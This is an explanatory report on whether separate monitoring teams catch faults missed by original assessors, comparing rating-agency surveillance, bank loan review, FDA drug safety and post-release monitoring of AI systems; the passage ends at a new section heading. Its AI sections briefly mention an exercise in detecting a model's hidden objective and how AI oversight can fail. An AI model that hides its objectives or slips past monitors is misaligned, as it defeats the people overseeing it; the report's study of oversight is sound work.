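# Whether a separate monitoring team catches failures that the original assessors missed

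## How first assessment and later monitoring are divided

Organisations that lend money, rate bonds or release software tend to assess whether each case is sound enough before the money or product goes out, and to monitor it afterwards. They keep monitoring partly because the first decision may have been wrong and partly because circumstances change. In a small firm one person may do both jobs. Large banks and rating agencies commonly give them to different teams, and AI developers now do something similar, in the hope that the second team will catch what the first one missed.

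In this report, the original assessors judge a product, loan or model before its approval or release, and the monitoring team watches it afterwards. The monitoring team counts as separate only if its members are not the original assessors and do not report to them. Rating agencies and financial supervisors call the later monitoring "surveillance".

### Three arrangements

A rating agency publishes opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, usually as letter grades that run down from AAA. Under the published procedures of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, a lead analyst first gathers information from public sources and from the issuer, which is selling the bond. A committee then assigns the grade. If the bond is backed by a pool of loans, the agency may pass it to a surveillance group after rating it. S&P Global Ratings has separate policies for assigning ratings, for rating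 committees and for surveillance, all attached to its *Form NRSRO*, the registration document that a US rating agency files with its regulator.

Surveillance after a rating is released is largely screening. S&P Global Ratings (2022) gives the example of collateralised loan obligations, which are bonds backed by a pool of company loans. Its analysts check the periodic reports from each deal's trustee for meaningful changes, such as more defaults in the pool or a thinner cushion against losses. If they conclude that a rating change is a reasonable possibility, they may refer the deal to a committee, which decides on the rating.

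Analysts monitoring a mortgage bond can track late payments, foreclosures and losses for the pool as a whole, or they can get updated files on every loan and rate the deal again at current house prices. Frank Raiter, who had run S&P's ratings of mortgage bonds, described both methods to senators in 2010, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-673, Volume 3*. He testified that the choice can produce "dramatically different results", and that surveillance fees were "very much smaller" than the fees for the first rating.

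In a bank, the original assessor is typically a loan officer, who deals with the borrower and gives the loan a risk rating, subject to any approvals the bank requires. A loan review unit (also called credit risk review) then checks a selection of loans. The *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems* (2020) sets out what four US regulators regard as good practice, but it is not binding. The regulators are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA). Under the guidance, a review is independent when the reviewers have no control over the loan, take no part in the approval process and are not influenced by those who do. They look at significant loans about once a year, on renewal, or sooner if there are warning signs, and they report directly to the board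 of directors or one of its committees, typically every quarter.

When loan reviewers rate a loan lower than the lender did, their rating typically prevails unless further information supports the higher one. The regulators also want every weakness that reviewers note to reach the board, because letting management decide which findings are material could compromise the reviewers' independence.

The loan officer, however, continues to monitor the loan. The same guidance tells banks to rely mainly on lending staff to spot trouble, because frequent contact with borrowers usually lets them see problems first, but it also warns against relying on them too much. A bank therefore has two sets of people watching the same loan, while a bond that moves to a surveillance group may have only one. Small banks can let one loan officer review another's loans, provided the reviewer had no part in making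 or approving them and earns nothing from the rating. This arrangement only just meets the definition of "separate", since both officers may report to the same head of lending.

Some loans do pass completely from one team to another. In its July 2026 examiners' handbook, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, the OCC describes banks where specialists in troubled loans advise the loan officer until an event fixed in advance requires the officer to hand the loan over to them. By then somebody has already noticed the problem, so the specialists mostly take over the job of acting on it.

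AI developers divide assessment and monitoring in a similar but looser way. One team tests a model before release, for instance by trying to provoke harmful answers, and other people watch how the released model behaves and how customers use it. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that testing before release happens mostly in controlled environments. They want monitoring after release to check that a system works reliably in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs and reveal unexpected consequences.

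They also found the practice immature. Methods and even vocabulary differ across the field, and practitioners at their workshops repeatedly asked for guidance. Bank regulators have a settled account of who reviews whom, but this field does not yet have one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the neighbouring field, leaves out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable.

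### Missed failures and later failures

A fault discovered in a loan or a model after release can be a missed failure or a later failure. A missed failure existed at release, but the original assessors did not find it. A later failure arose after release because the world, the users or the product changed. Only missed failures show that the original assessors erred. If a flood destroys a sound borrower's factory two years after the loan is made, the monitoring team may do excellent work in noticing the problem early, but it has not caught a mistake by the original assessors.

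Failures that the first assessment missed can look the same from outside as failures that arose later. S&P Global Ratings' general criteria, *Principles Of Credit Ratings* (2011), recognize that when a pool of assets performs differently from what analysts expected, the difference may reveal weaknesses "not previously apparent". Those would be missed failures. But a rise in defaults could equally come from a recession that began last month, and analysts can't tell which from the default figures alone. Rao and colleagues' reasons for monitoring AI also include both kinds. They trace unforeseen outputs to causes such as randomness in the model, which was present at release, and changing inputs, which may not have been.

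Some faults don't fall clearly under either first assessment or later monitoring. The OCC's handbook gives a made-up example of a bank that refinances a medical office building. Examiners look at the ratio of the building's net operating income to its yearly loan payments, which has to stay above 1 for the rent to cover the debt. The ratio starts at 1.28 and falls to 1.15 by the end of the third year because a small space is empty, insurance costs more and interest rates have gone up. The largest tenant then hints that it may leave when its lease runs out a year later, and the bank projects a ratio of 0.89 for the year after that.

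The OCC uses the example to teach stress testing, but it also shows how hard it can be to tell a failure of the first assessment from a later one. The vacancy and higher interest rates came after approval, which suggests a later failure, but the bank knew when it lent that the rate was fixed for only the first twelve months, and it presumably had the lease on file. If a careful lender would have refused the loan because it depended so heavily on one tenant and on interest rates, then the loan was flawed from the start and later events only exposed the flaw. A workable rule is to ask whether the original decision was wrong given the risks already present, even if those risks had not yet caused any damage. Reasonable people will still classify some cases differently.

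### The six-month loan review test

US bank examiners have had to make this distinction in practice for leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry heavy debt relative to their earnings. Examiners rate a sound loan "pass" and give other loans one of several worse ratings, together known as "non-pass". They expect banks not to make loans that are non-pass from the start, so they have to decide how to treat a loan that starts as a pass and soon becomes non-pass.

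The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, issued in November 2014, covers loans that are downgraded to non-pass soon after they are made, typically within six months. Under this guidance, the bank should review its rating documents and decision-making from both the start of the loan and the downgrade. Its loan review unit should then assess whether the factors behind the downgrade existed at the start or came from later deterioration in the borrower's finances. Examiners consider the result when they judge how well the bank makes loans.

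The regulators did not explain why they chose six months. They probably reasoned that little can change in that time, so a downgrade within it is a fair reason to suspect the original decision. But the test applies only after a downgrade, so it covers only faults that somebody has already noticed, and it misses any fault that takes a year to appear.

One dispute shows how hard the sorting can be. In early 2017 examiners reviewed a leveraged loan and rated it non-pass as of the day it was made, which in the terms used here is a missed failure. The arranging bank appealed, and the OCC published an account of the outcome. The bank argued that the company was performing well during underwriting, and that the figures available up to closing, five months later, did not justify a downgrade. For three quarters after closing, the company fell modestly short of its plan. The deterioration became fully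 apparent only with the fourth quarter's results, which showed slower revenue and earnings and a dividend to the company's owner. Projections revised twelve months after closing showed the borrower unable to repay even half its debt within seven years.

Three senior examiners heard the appeal and sided with the bank. They found that the pass rating had been right at the start and that the loan had gone bad later. The bank accepted the loan's current rating of "substandard", so the dispute was only about when it had gone bad. Professional examiners with access to the same file disagreed about this. We cannot tell from one case how often that happens, but it is a reason for caution about any count of missed failures, since somebody had to make a similar judgement about each one.

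The case also shows that the test is ambiguous. In the 2014 answer, the test is whether the causes existed at the start, while the bank defended its rating on the information it had at the time. These two standards can give different results when, for example, a borrower has forged its accounts. The fault exists on day one, but the loan officer may have had no fair chance of finding it. By the definition above, this is a missed failure and the rating was wrong, though it would be harsh to call the officer careless.

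The test no longer applies everywhere. In December 2025, the OCC and FDIC (2025) rescinded the leveraged lending guidance, including the six-month test. They said the guidance as a whole was too restrictive and had pushed lending towards firms outside bank regulation, but they did not single out the six-month test. The Federal Reserve had not rescinded the guidance at the time, according to the law firm White & Case in *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*. The OCC's 2026 handbook keeps the underlying idea by recommending "postmortem" reviews of problem loans. These commonly compare the borrower's finances at approval with its finances over time, and check whether the bank identified the problem and changed the rating promptly. They have no six-month limit, so they can catch slow faults that the older test would miss.

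### Four steps of delay

Finding a fault is of little use after the money has gone. Detection lag is the time between a fault arising and someone acting on it. It helps to break this lag into four steps: the fault arises, a signal of it appears, someone notices the signal, and someone acts.

In a hypothetical case, a bank lends on 1 March to a packaging company that gets half its revenue from one customer. The loan officer has misread the customer's contract and believes the customer is tied in for five years, when it can leave at a month's notice. On 10 June the company sends the bank quarterly accounts showing a sharp drop in orders from that customer. A loan review analyst reads them on 14 June, checks the contract and sees the mistake. The loan officer disagrees, a committee postpones the matter twice, and the bank downgrades the loan and stops further lending to the company on 2 December.

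| Step | Date | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The fault exists | 1 March | – |
| A signal exists | 10 June | 101 |
| Someone notices | 14 June | 4 |
| Someone acts | 2 December | 171 |

The total is 276 days, of which the analyst took four. Anyone who measured only how quickly the monitoring team reads incoming documents would conclude that it had done very well. Suppose instead that the bank reviews the loan once a year and acts the day after it finds a problem. The accounts then sit unread for 264 days, until the following 1 March, and the bank acts on 2 March. The total is 366 days because the bank notices the problem so late, even though it acts a day after finding it.

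The remedies also differ. More frequent reviews shorten the time between a signal appearing and someone noticing it, but they don't stop a committee from repeatedly postponing action. Authority to downgrade a loan over the lender's objection helps with that. Closer attention to incoming accounts would not have shortened the first 101 days, because the accounts contained no sign of the problem. Somebody would have had to reopen the original file and reread the contract.

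### What a separate team adds

A monitoring team can be judged by its conditional catch rate, which is the share of the faults missed by the original assessors that the team finds. If a bank's loan officers let through 20 faulty loans and loan review finds 8 of them within a year, the rate is 40 per cent. This is a better measure than the number of faults found, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were to find. In practice, the total number of missed faults is difficult to establish because faults that nobody has found do not appear in anyone's records.

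Even a well-measured catch rate would not show whether the team should be separate, because the loan officers would have kept talking to their borrowers and might have found some of the faults themselves. If they had found 6 of those 8 faults in the same year, separation would have added 2. If they had found all 8 but three months later, separation would have gained the bank three months on each loan, and the value of that time depends on how much the bank could still have recovered. Separation could also cause the bank to miss a fault, if an officer would have learned something over lunch with a borrower that never reached the reviewers' file.

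No one can observe the same loan both with a separate monitoring team and with its original assessors. To learn what a separate team finds sooner than the original assessors would have, researchers have to compare cases that changed hands with similar cases that did not. Banks are a natural place to do this, since some move a troubled loan to new staff and others leave it with the officer who made it.

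## The case for a separate monitoring team

Regulators and rating agencies backed separate monitoring teams before there was much evidence that they work. In May 2008, after the agencies had downgraded large numbers of mortgage bonds, an international body of securities regulators suggested separate teams as one way to keep later reviews objective. A month earlier, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) had noted in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* that many organisations, including Moody's and S&P, rotate staff for similar reasons. They wrote that no empirical study had yet shown that rotation improves incentives, and then presented one that did. The case for separation therefore began as reasoning about motives and information, and much of that reasoning is good.

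### What its supporters said

Peter D'Erchia ran surveillance of structured finance (bonds backed by pools of loans or other debts) at Standard & Poor's from 1997 to 2008. He defended his group's approach in April 2010 at the Senate hearing where Frank Raiter also testified, published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Once S&P had rated a new mortgage bond, it passed the bond to D'Erchia's group. His analysts then used the loans' actual performance, rather than the forecasts the original analysts had made, to judge whether the bond still had enough protection against losses.

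D'Erchia said the methods differed partly for a practical reason, because different information is available before and after a rating. But he also thought the difference was useful in itself, as "a form of analytical check and balance". Every bond went through two kinds of analysis, which he considered more robust than repeating the first. He was defending his own record to senators who wanted to know why his group had not downgraded mortgage bonds sooner, but his argument could be right even if the group was slow.

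The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' body, put more weight on having different people do the monitoring. Its report *The Role of Credit Rating Agencies in Structured Finance Markets* (2008) said that some agencies already monitored bonds with different analysts and committee members, to get "a new perspective" and to avoid relying on people who might feel "obligated to stand by their original ratings". It added that an agency may be reluctant to review a rating, particularly if the analysts who assigned it also monitor it.

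IOSCO recommended only that agencies take steps to review and downgrade structured finance ratings objectively, using separate teams "or other suitable means". Five large agencies, A.M. Best, DBRS, Fitch, Moody's and S&P, had already gone further in a discussion paper of December 2007, proposing to use separate surveillance teams routinely. By the 2010 hearing, Moody's had put all its structured finance surveillance under one leadership, according to its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel.

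IOSCO's current *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2015) still does not require agencies to use separate teams for initial ratings and monitoring. If an agency does, each team must have the expertise and resources to do its work on time. IOSCO previously applied this provision only to structured finance but now applies it to all ratings. The code also suggests a cheaper way to limit bias, by having analysts from other fields work on a rating alongside those who normally cover the borrower.

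European regulators were somewhat more supportive of separate teams. CESR (2008), the Committee of European Securities Regulators, supported dedicated monitoring teams for structured finance, and a large majority of the market participants who responded to its request for views wanted different teams for the first rating and for monitoring. In banking, the 2020 guidance from the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and NCUA says that a review independent of lending "can provide a more objective assessment of credit quality". The FDIC recorded that some who commented on the draft acknowledged that independent reviewers play a "critical and independent assurance role".

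### Why a second team might find more

IOSCO's main argument is that a separate team has less reason to avoid a downgrade. An analyst who voted for a AAA rating in March and sees late payments pile up in September has to admit a mistake to downgrade the bond, while a colleague who took no part in the vote can do it without embarrassment. The colleague may even gain from the downgrade, since Hertzberg and colleagues argue that loan officers who report a predecessor's problems show skill at spotting them.

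A separate monitoring team may also be under less commercial pressure. Before a bond comes out, the bank arranging it can approach several agencies and hire whichever offers the best rating, a practice known as ratings shopping. Witnesses from both Moody's and S&P told the Senate that this happened. D'Erchia said it did not happen in surveillance, because the rating already existed and he "had 100 percent market share." This is a real advantage, but it doesn't remove the pressure completely, because a bank whose old bond is downgraded may also be choosing an agency to rate its next one.

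This freedom from past judgements probably wears off. A surveillance analyst who confirms a rating at the first annual review has a judgement to defend by the second. An organisation that separates the teams mainly for this reason would also have to keep rotating people within the monitoring team.

D'Erchia's own argument was about data. Before release, an assessor can only forecast. In IOSCO's example of a mortgage bond, an analyst might predict that in a very severe downturn 40 per cent of the loans would default and half the money owed on them would be lost. The pool would then lose 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 per cent. To earn a AAA rating, the bond therefore needs lower-ranking bonds and other funds equal to 20 per cent of the pool to absorb losses first. If either prediction is too low, that protection will be too small.

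D'Erchia's group worked from monthly reports of late payments and losses. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that these reports were a "luxury" that analysts of new bonds did not have. He said he did not need to predict because "I can see what was happening."

This is a very good reason to monitor, but the original analysts could read the same monthly reports. To justify a separate team, its supporters need to show that monitoring takes different skills, or that the original analysts would never get round to it.

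Both points have some merit. According to CESR, computers checked each month's or quarter's figures against preset triggers, and an analyst formally reviewed a bond if it breached one, and otherwise once a year. Rating a new bond means studying one deal closely and going back and forth with the bank arranging it. A surveillance analyst instead follows many deals at once and has to notice which are drifting and whether similar deals are drifting too. In late 2006, for instance, D'Erchia's group began to track all the mortgage bonds issued in 2005 and 2006 together, month by month. An analyst who followed only their own deals could not have made that comparison. Some respondents to CESR also wanted monitoring teams to work out how future economic trends might affect existing ratings, which takes another skill.

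CESR found that the agencies had traditionally had no dedicated monitoring staff for some kinds of structured bond. They began to correct this only after the summer of 2007. An analyst who did both jobs would probably put rating new bonds ahead of monitoring old ones, because new bonds come with a client and a closing date. The agencies told CESR that the two kinds of work did not compete for staff, but CESR still doubted that they could review large numbers of ratings quickly if a whole class of bonds went bad.

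A second team may also change how the original assessors behave. Hertzberg and colleagues explain why, using the example of loan officers, who both look after a borrower and report on its health. A bad report suggests that the officer has done a poor job of looking after the borrower, so the officer is tempted to hold it back. If a successor is about to take over and is likely to find the problem, the officer is better off reporting it first, because being found out is worse than admitting it. The idea dates back to at least 1982, when the economist Bengt Holmström wrote that rotation gives "independent readings of the circumstances in which tasks are being carried out".

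The threat of being found out makes an officer candid only if the reviewer is likely enough to find the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the officer loses one unit of reputation by admitting a problem, three if the reviewer finds it hidden, and none if nobody finds it. If the reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of finding the problem, the officer loses 0.6 units on average by hiding it, and so keeps quiet. If the chance is 60 per cent, the average loss rises to 1.8 units, and the officer should speak up. Admitting the problem becomes the better choice once the chance passes one in three.

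Hertzberg and colleagues found that officers at a large bank in Argentina reported bad news more accurately when a handover was near. Those officers expected a successor to take over the whole job, whereas a loan review unit only checks it, but the officer's incentive is much the same. If a monitoring team has this effect, some of its value will never appear in its own figures, because officers will report the problems themselves and the team may seem to find very little.

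### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

All this suggests that a second team could find faults that the first one missed. How many it finds depends on whether the two teams tend to miss the same things, which supporters of separation rarely discuss explicitly.

Suppose 100 products have flaws and the original assessors catch 80 before release. The other 20 reach customers. Suppose also that the monitoring team would catch 60 if it checked all 100. If its misses are independent of the assessors' misses, it would catch 60 per cent of the remaining 20, or 12. But if it uses the same methods as the assessors, it will tend to find the same flaws, and might catch only 4 of the 20.

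| Monitoring team | Finds among the 80 that assessors caught | Finds among the 20 that assessors missed | Total in a test on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to the assessors' | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Same methods as the assessors | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Weaker team, very different methods | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The teams in the top two rows would get the same mark in the test, although one is three times as useful as the other. The team in the bottom row would get the worst mark but is the most useful of the three, because it catches 16 of the 20 failures that the assessors missed, a conditional catch rate of 80 per cent.

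The test is misleading because most of its marks are for flaws that the assessors have already dealt with. In this example, a score of 60 is compatible with any conditional catch rate. All 60 finds could be among the 80 flaws that the assessors caught, in which case the second team adds nothing, or they could include all 20 that the assessors missed. An organisation that hires good people for its monitoring team but checks nothing else could end up anywhere between the two.

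The teams' misses can also overlap when they use different methods, because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. Say 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and 50 are hard, and the assessors catch all the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. Working separately on the same 100 flaws, the monitoring team would find 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones, which again makes 60. But the 20 flaws the assessors miss are all hard, and the team finds only 30 per cent of hard flaws, so it would catch 6 of them. The earlier figure of 12 is therefore closer to a hopeful estimate than a typical one.

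A catch rate also means little without a deadline, because every monitoring team finds a bad loan once the borrower stops paying.

### New people, new data or a new method

IOSCO's argument about motive applies to only some of the 20. A newcomer will act on a fault that the original analysts partly saw but did not want to admit. But if the rating was wrong because the analysts' model assumed that house prices would hold up, a newcomer who runs the same model will get the same answer and have no particular reason to doubt it.

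Monitoring teams can also inherit mistakes when they reuse earlier work to save time. According to CESR, agencies spent less on monitoring than on first ratings because computers did much of the early checking and somebody had already analysed the deal's structure and legal framework. These savings are sensible, but if the first team misread a contract and the second team relies on its reading, the second team's conditional catch rate for that kind of fault is close to zero, however open-minded its analysts are.

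D'Erchia's two methods are a better answer to this problem than new people alone, because late payments will show up whatever the original model assumed. But he testified that his group struggled to get up-to-date credit scores and house values, which help show that a loan is in danger before the borrower misses a payment. S&P had also traditionally looked for at least 12 months of payment history in its surveillance analysis. A method that relies on that much history can be good at finding faults that show up in payments, but still find almost none of them in the first year.

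Retesting, which means applying an improved method to products already released, could find some of these faults earlier. Senator Carl Levin asked D'Erchia whether S&P retested old mortgage bonds when it made its rating model stricter. "Traditionally, no," he answered, explaining that he had the actual payment figures to go by. Agencies similarly told CESR that they saw no need to review older bonds under the new method because those bonds were often performing as expected. But a bond can perform as expected for a year or two in good times and still have too thin a cushion for a bad recession. A better model might detect that weakness before it shows up in the payment figures.

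Under IOSCO's 2015 code, agencies should apply a changed method to the existing ratings it affects within a reasonable time. The original analysts could do this without a second team. The code also provides for regular reviews of the methods by senior managers who are, where feasible, independent of the people who assign the ratings. When both teams use the same model, independent review of the model may matter more than the independence of the analysts who run it.

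## The case against relying on a separate team

A monitoring team can know less about a loan than the officer who made it, even if the team is willing to admit that the loan is bad. The team can also learn of a fault too late, or learn of it in time but lack the power to act. Critics have raised all three problems, mostly in different industries. They also worry that the original assessors will take less care if they know someone will check their work later.

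### What a handover loses

Some of what an original assessor knows never reaches the file, so a successor doesn't learn it. A loan officer may have accepted a sales forecast despite finding the finance director evasive, or approved a loan on the understanding that the owner's daughter would soon take over the business. Economists call this soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to write down or verify.

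*Soft Information And The Cost Of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2014) argues that a bank branch manager's successor can verify little of what the manager learned by meeting borrowers. The paper studies a state-owned bank in India that lends to small farmers. These farmers typically file no tax returns and have no credit history, so the manager meets each one before lending.

Similar complaints come from firms that use the "three lines of defence", a common way of dividing up risk management. The first line runs the business and manages its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial standards body FMSB, lists siloed knowledge among the difficulties to which the model has contributed. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how AI companies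 could adopt the model, but also reports the criticism that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. That is worse than working from a file known to be incomplete, which reviewers can at least ask questions about.

Supporters can reply that a separate team can check a decision while the original assessor keeps the case. In loan review, the loan officer stays in touch with the borrower, so the bank keeps the soft information. The objection is much stronger against a rating agency that hands a bond over entirely to a surveillance group.

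Familiarity can also mislead. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, studied 1,263 US firms that S&P rated between 1986 and 2005. Firms that had been with the agency for 11 years were rated about 0.6 of a step higher on the rating scale than otherwise similar firms with a one-year relationship. If S&P had learned something reassuring about its long-standing clients, they should have defaulted less often than similar firms, but they did not. Mählmann suggests that firms learn which information earns a better rating, or that the agency favours clients who bring it a lot of business. Because the study measured relationships with S&P as a whole, and a new analyst there might be influenced in the same ways, it is weak evidence for rotating people. It still suggests that long acquaintance need not improve judgement.

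### When two people share the blame

Bhowal and colleagues also argue that a handover reduces effort. Suppose an officer makes a loan shortly before moving to another branch, and a successor has to monitor it and collect the money. If the borrower defaults, the bank cannot tell whether the first officer chose badly or the second monitored badly, so each can expect only part of the blame.

In their model, an officer keeps working on a loan as long as the expected gain outweighs the extra effort. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1,000 units more to an officer than a default, and an extra day of checks raises the chance of repayment by 5 percentage points but takes effort equivalent to 40 units. An officer with sole responsibility expects to gain 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units, and does the checks. An officer who shares the credit equally with a successor expects to gain only 25 and skips them. The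 successor has the same reason to do less monitoring, so both put less effort into the loan.

This result assumes that nobody can verify either officer's effort. Hertzberg and colleagues found that officers report more accurately before a handover, but that effect requires a successor who can uncover what the officer has hidden. Both can be true because a successor will soon discover that a borrower has been paying late, but may never discover that the predecessor didn't visit the farm.

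Organisations can make blame easier to assign. The Bank of England's *Response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the commission's warning that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The response backs rules that hold senior individuals responsible for key tasks even when they delegate the work. According to the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the commission also criticised banks for blurring the three lines of defence. The commission apparently thought banks had divided the work badly, which is not a reason to stop dividing it.

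### Whether a second check weakens the first

Assessors may also relax because they know a second team exists. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason he gave was "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they believe others will do the job.

A small drop in the number of flawed products the assessors catch can cancel the gain from a weak second check. In the earlier example of 100 flawed products, the assessors catch 80 before release. A monitoring team that uses the same methods finds 4 of the remaining 20, a conditional catch rate of 20 per cent, which brings the total to 84. If the assessors relax a little and catch only 75, the team finds 5 of the remaining 25 at the same rate, and the total is 80, no more than the assessors first caught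 alone.

| | Flaws that reach customers | Found by the monitoring team | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring team | 20 | – | 20 |
| Monitoring team, assessors as careful as before | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Monitoring team, assessors less careful | 25 | 5 | 20 |

In the last row, the organisation pays for a second team and still has as many undiscovered flaws as it had without one. It is slightly worse off, because five more flawed products reach customers before anyone notices.

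The better the monitoring team, the more careless the assessors would have to become to cancel out its benefit. If the team caught 60 per cent of the flaws the assessors missed, the assessors would have to let through 50 flaws instead of 20 before the benefit disappeared. The example also slightly understates the benefit, because careless assessors will probably miss some easy flaws, and the team should find more than 20 per cent of those.

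Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument in *How a System Backfires*. Shirking wasted some of the benefit of extra guards but did not by itself make the site less secure. Extra guards did reduce security when the simulation included insider threats, because a larger force gave terrorists more chances to infiltrate it. The simulation rests on assumed relationships, so it shows what could happen, not how real guards behave. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

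The threat of exposure has the opposite effect, encouraging assessors to take more care. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the monitoring team does when it finds a fault. The person who approved the product has more reason to be careful if the team brings the fault back to them, and less if the team fixes it without telling them.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

Many monitoring teams review a case only after a trigger, such as a missed payment, a complaint or a reported accident. If the trigger is itself a sign of damage, the team can only confirm a failure that is already apparent, and it may find little that customers would not have found themselves.

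In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of maintaining AI systems by waiting for errors and patching each one. In 2023 a car running an automated driving system had a fatal crash involving a parked fire engine. Chang and colleagues infer from the lack of further reports that the developer fixed that particular problem. In 2025 the same system had a potentially fatal crash involving a parked school bus. They attribute both crashes to a failure to handle public service vehicles stopped in traffic with pedestrians nearby, and argue that the first fix was too narrow to prevent the second crash.

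They also show mathematically why the last faults take so long to surface. Suppose a system has M undiscovered faults, each round of use tests one of the M situations at random, and developers fix an exposed fault with probability p. When s faults remain, the chance of exposing and fixing one in a given round is p × s/M, so the average wait is M/(p × s) rounds. The waits add up to (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M). With 100 faults and an 80 per cent chance of fixing each one that appears, developers need an average of about 648 rounds to fix them all. The last ten faults account for about 366 of those rounds.

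Chang and colleagues propose tracing each error to its cause and fixing every fault that shares it. If the 100 faults come from ten causes with ten faults each, the average falls to about 73 rounds, even when the broader fix works only 40 per cent of the time. The advantage shrinks when faults have little in common, and no cause can be traced until it has produced an error.

The objection is to making a team wait for signs of damage before it can retest, not to making the team separate. The original assessors would wait just as long for the same crash. In the earlier example of the packaging company, a reviewer free to reopen the file could have found the mistake in the first week, long before any poor accounts arrived.

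Waiting for others to report problems has advantages. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. With "police patrols", Congress looks for trouble itself, and with "fire alarms", it relies on affected people to report it. They argued that fire alarms can be more efficient, and a team with thousands of products to watch could make the same argument. But an alarm works only if somebody can tell that something is wrong, and a bondholder is unlikely to notice a cushion that is too thin. In AI, a participant at one of the workshops described by Rao and colleagues complained that the incidents people monitor depend heavily on news coverage.

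Supporters of monitoring reply that teams can look for earlier signals. Ziosi and colleagues list both reports of harm and data on how people use and integrate a model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests tracking how often a system declines to answer or a person overrides it. For AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, the paper recommends examining each action before it has any outside effect, which could stop a fault that nobody has yet reported.

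In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe existing monitoring of clinical AI as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They propose formal statistical tests for changes in the data and for worsening performance. Tests of the incoming data can begin before doctors know which predictions were right. However, tests for change are better suited to failures that develop later than to those the original assessors missed. If a model was wrong about some patients from the first day and remains equally wrong, these tests will detect nothing unless the hospital's patients differ from those in the original assessment.

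### A team that can only advise

A separate team can find a fault early and still achieve nothing if it has no power to act. The US Food and Drug Administration had this problem in the early 2000s. Its Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do about safety problems that appeared afterwards, while a separate Office of Drug Safety analysed reports of side effects. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the safety office mainly advised the Office of New Drugs and had no independent power to make decisions.

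GAO found that the FDA's safety staff were left out of some scientific advisory meetings organised by the office that approved drugs. They did not always learn how that office had responded to their recommendations, and their managers kept no systematic record of the recommendations or the responses. The safety office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years. GAO also noted reports that supervisors had discouraged some FDA scientists from raising questions about certain drugs. It examined only four drugs in depth and did not judge the science, so we cannot tell from its findings how often a harmful drug stayed on sale because of these arrangements.

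Changing the formal arrangements did not fully solve the problem. When GAO returned to the subject in 2009, most of the staff it interviewed in both offices thought the safety office's role had grown. But most of those in the safety office still said the approving office's view carried more weight.

AI monitoring teams can face similar limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a detected hazard may go unaddressed if nobody with authority to intervene receives the warning. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly, and complained about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring experts. A lack of data can also limit a monitoring team. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the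 training data failed.

Supporters of separate teams can fairly answer that these are reasons to give monitors more power. US regulators already expect a loan reviewer's lower rating to prevail in most disputes with the lender. The FDA example arguably strengthens the case for separation, because the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. But one can reasonably argue for leaving the final decision with someone who weighs benefits as well as risks. A team responsible only for safety is blamed for harmful drugs that stay on sale but not for the loss of useful ones, so it may withdraw too many.

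A compromise is to match the team's powers to the severity of the risk. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* sets out several responses, including keeping more detailed logs, pausing the system, asking a person to confirm an action, blocking the action, and isolating the system. A monitoring team could use the milder ones on its own authority and need someone else's agreement for the rest.

### Where the two sides disagree

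Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defence reduce risk, and thought that the way a company implements them probably matters most. Arguments about monitoring teams are easier to test when they are split into narrower questions:

1. Do newcomers recognise more failures than the people who made the original decision? Supporters expect them to be less defensive, while critics expect them to miss signs that only the original assessors would understand. Both effects could be real.

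2. Can monitors see a fault before it causes damage? This depends on whether the fault leaves an earlier trace, and on whether the team may retest a product that seems to be performing well.

3. Are monitors free to report what they find, and does anyone have to act on it? A formal right to report tells us little if supervisors discourage bad news or another office can ignore it.

4. Who usually finds failures first? If customers, journalists or outside researchers generally get there before the monitoring team, its independence adds little to detection, although the team may still help to limit the damage.

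## Whether people who did not make the first decision recognise failures sooner

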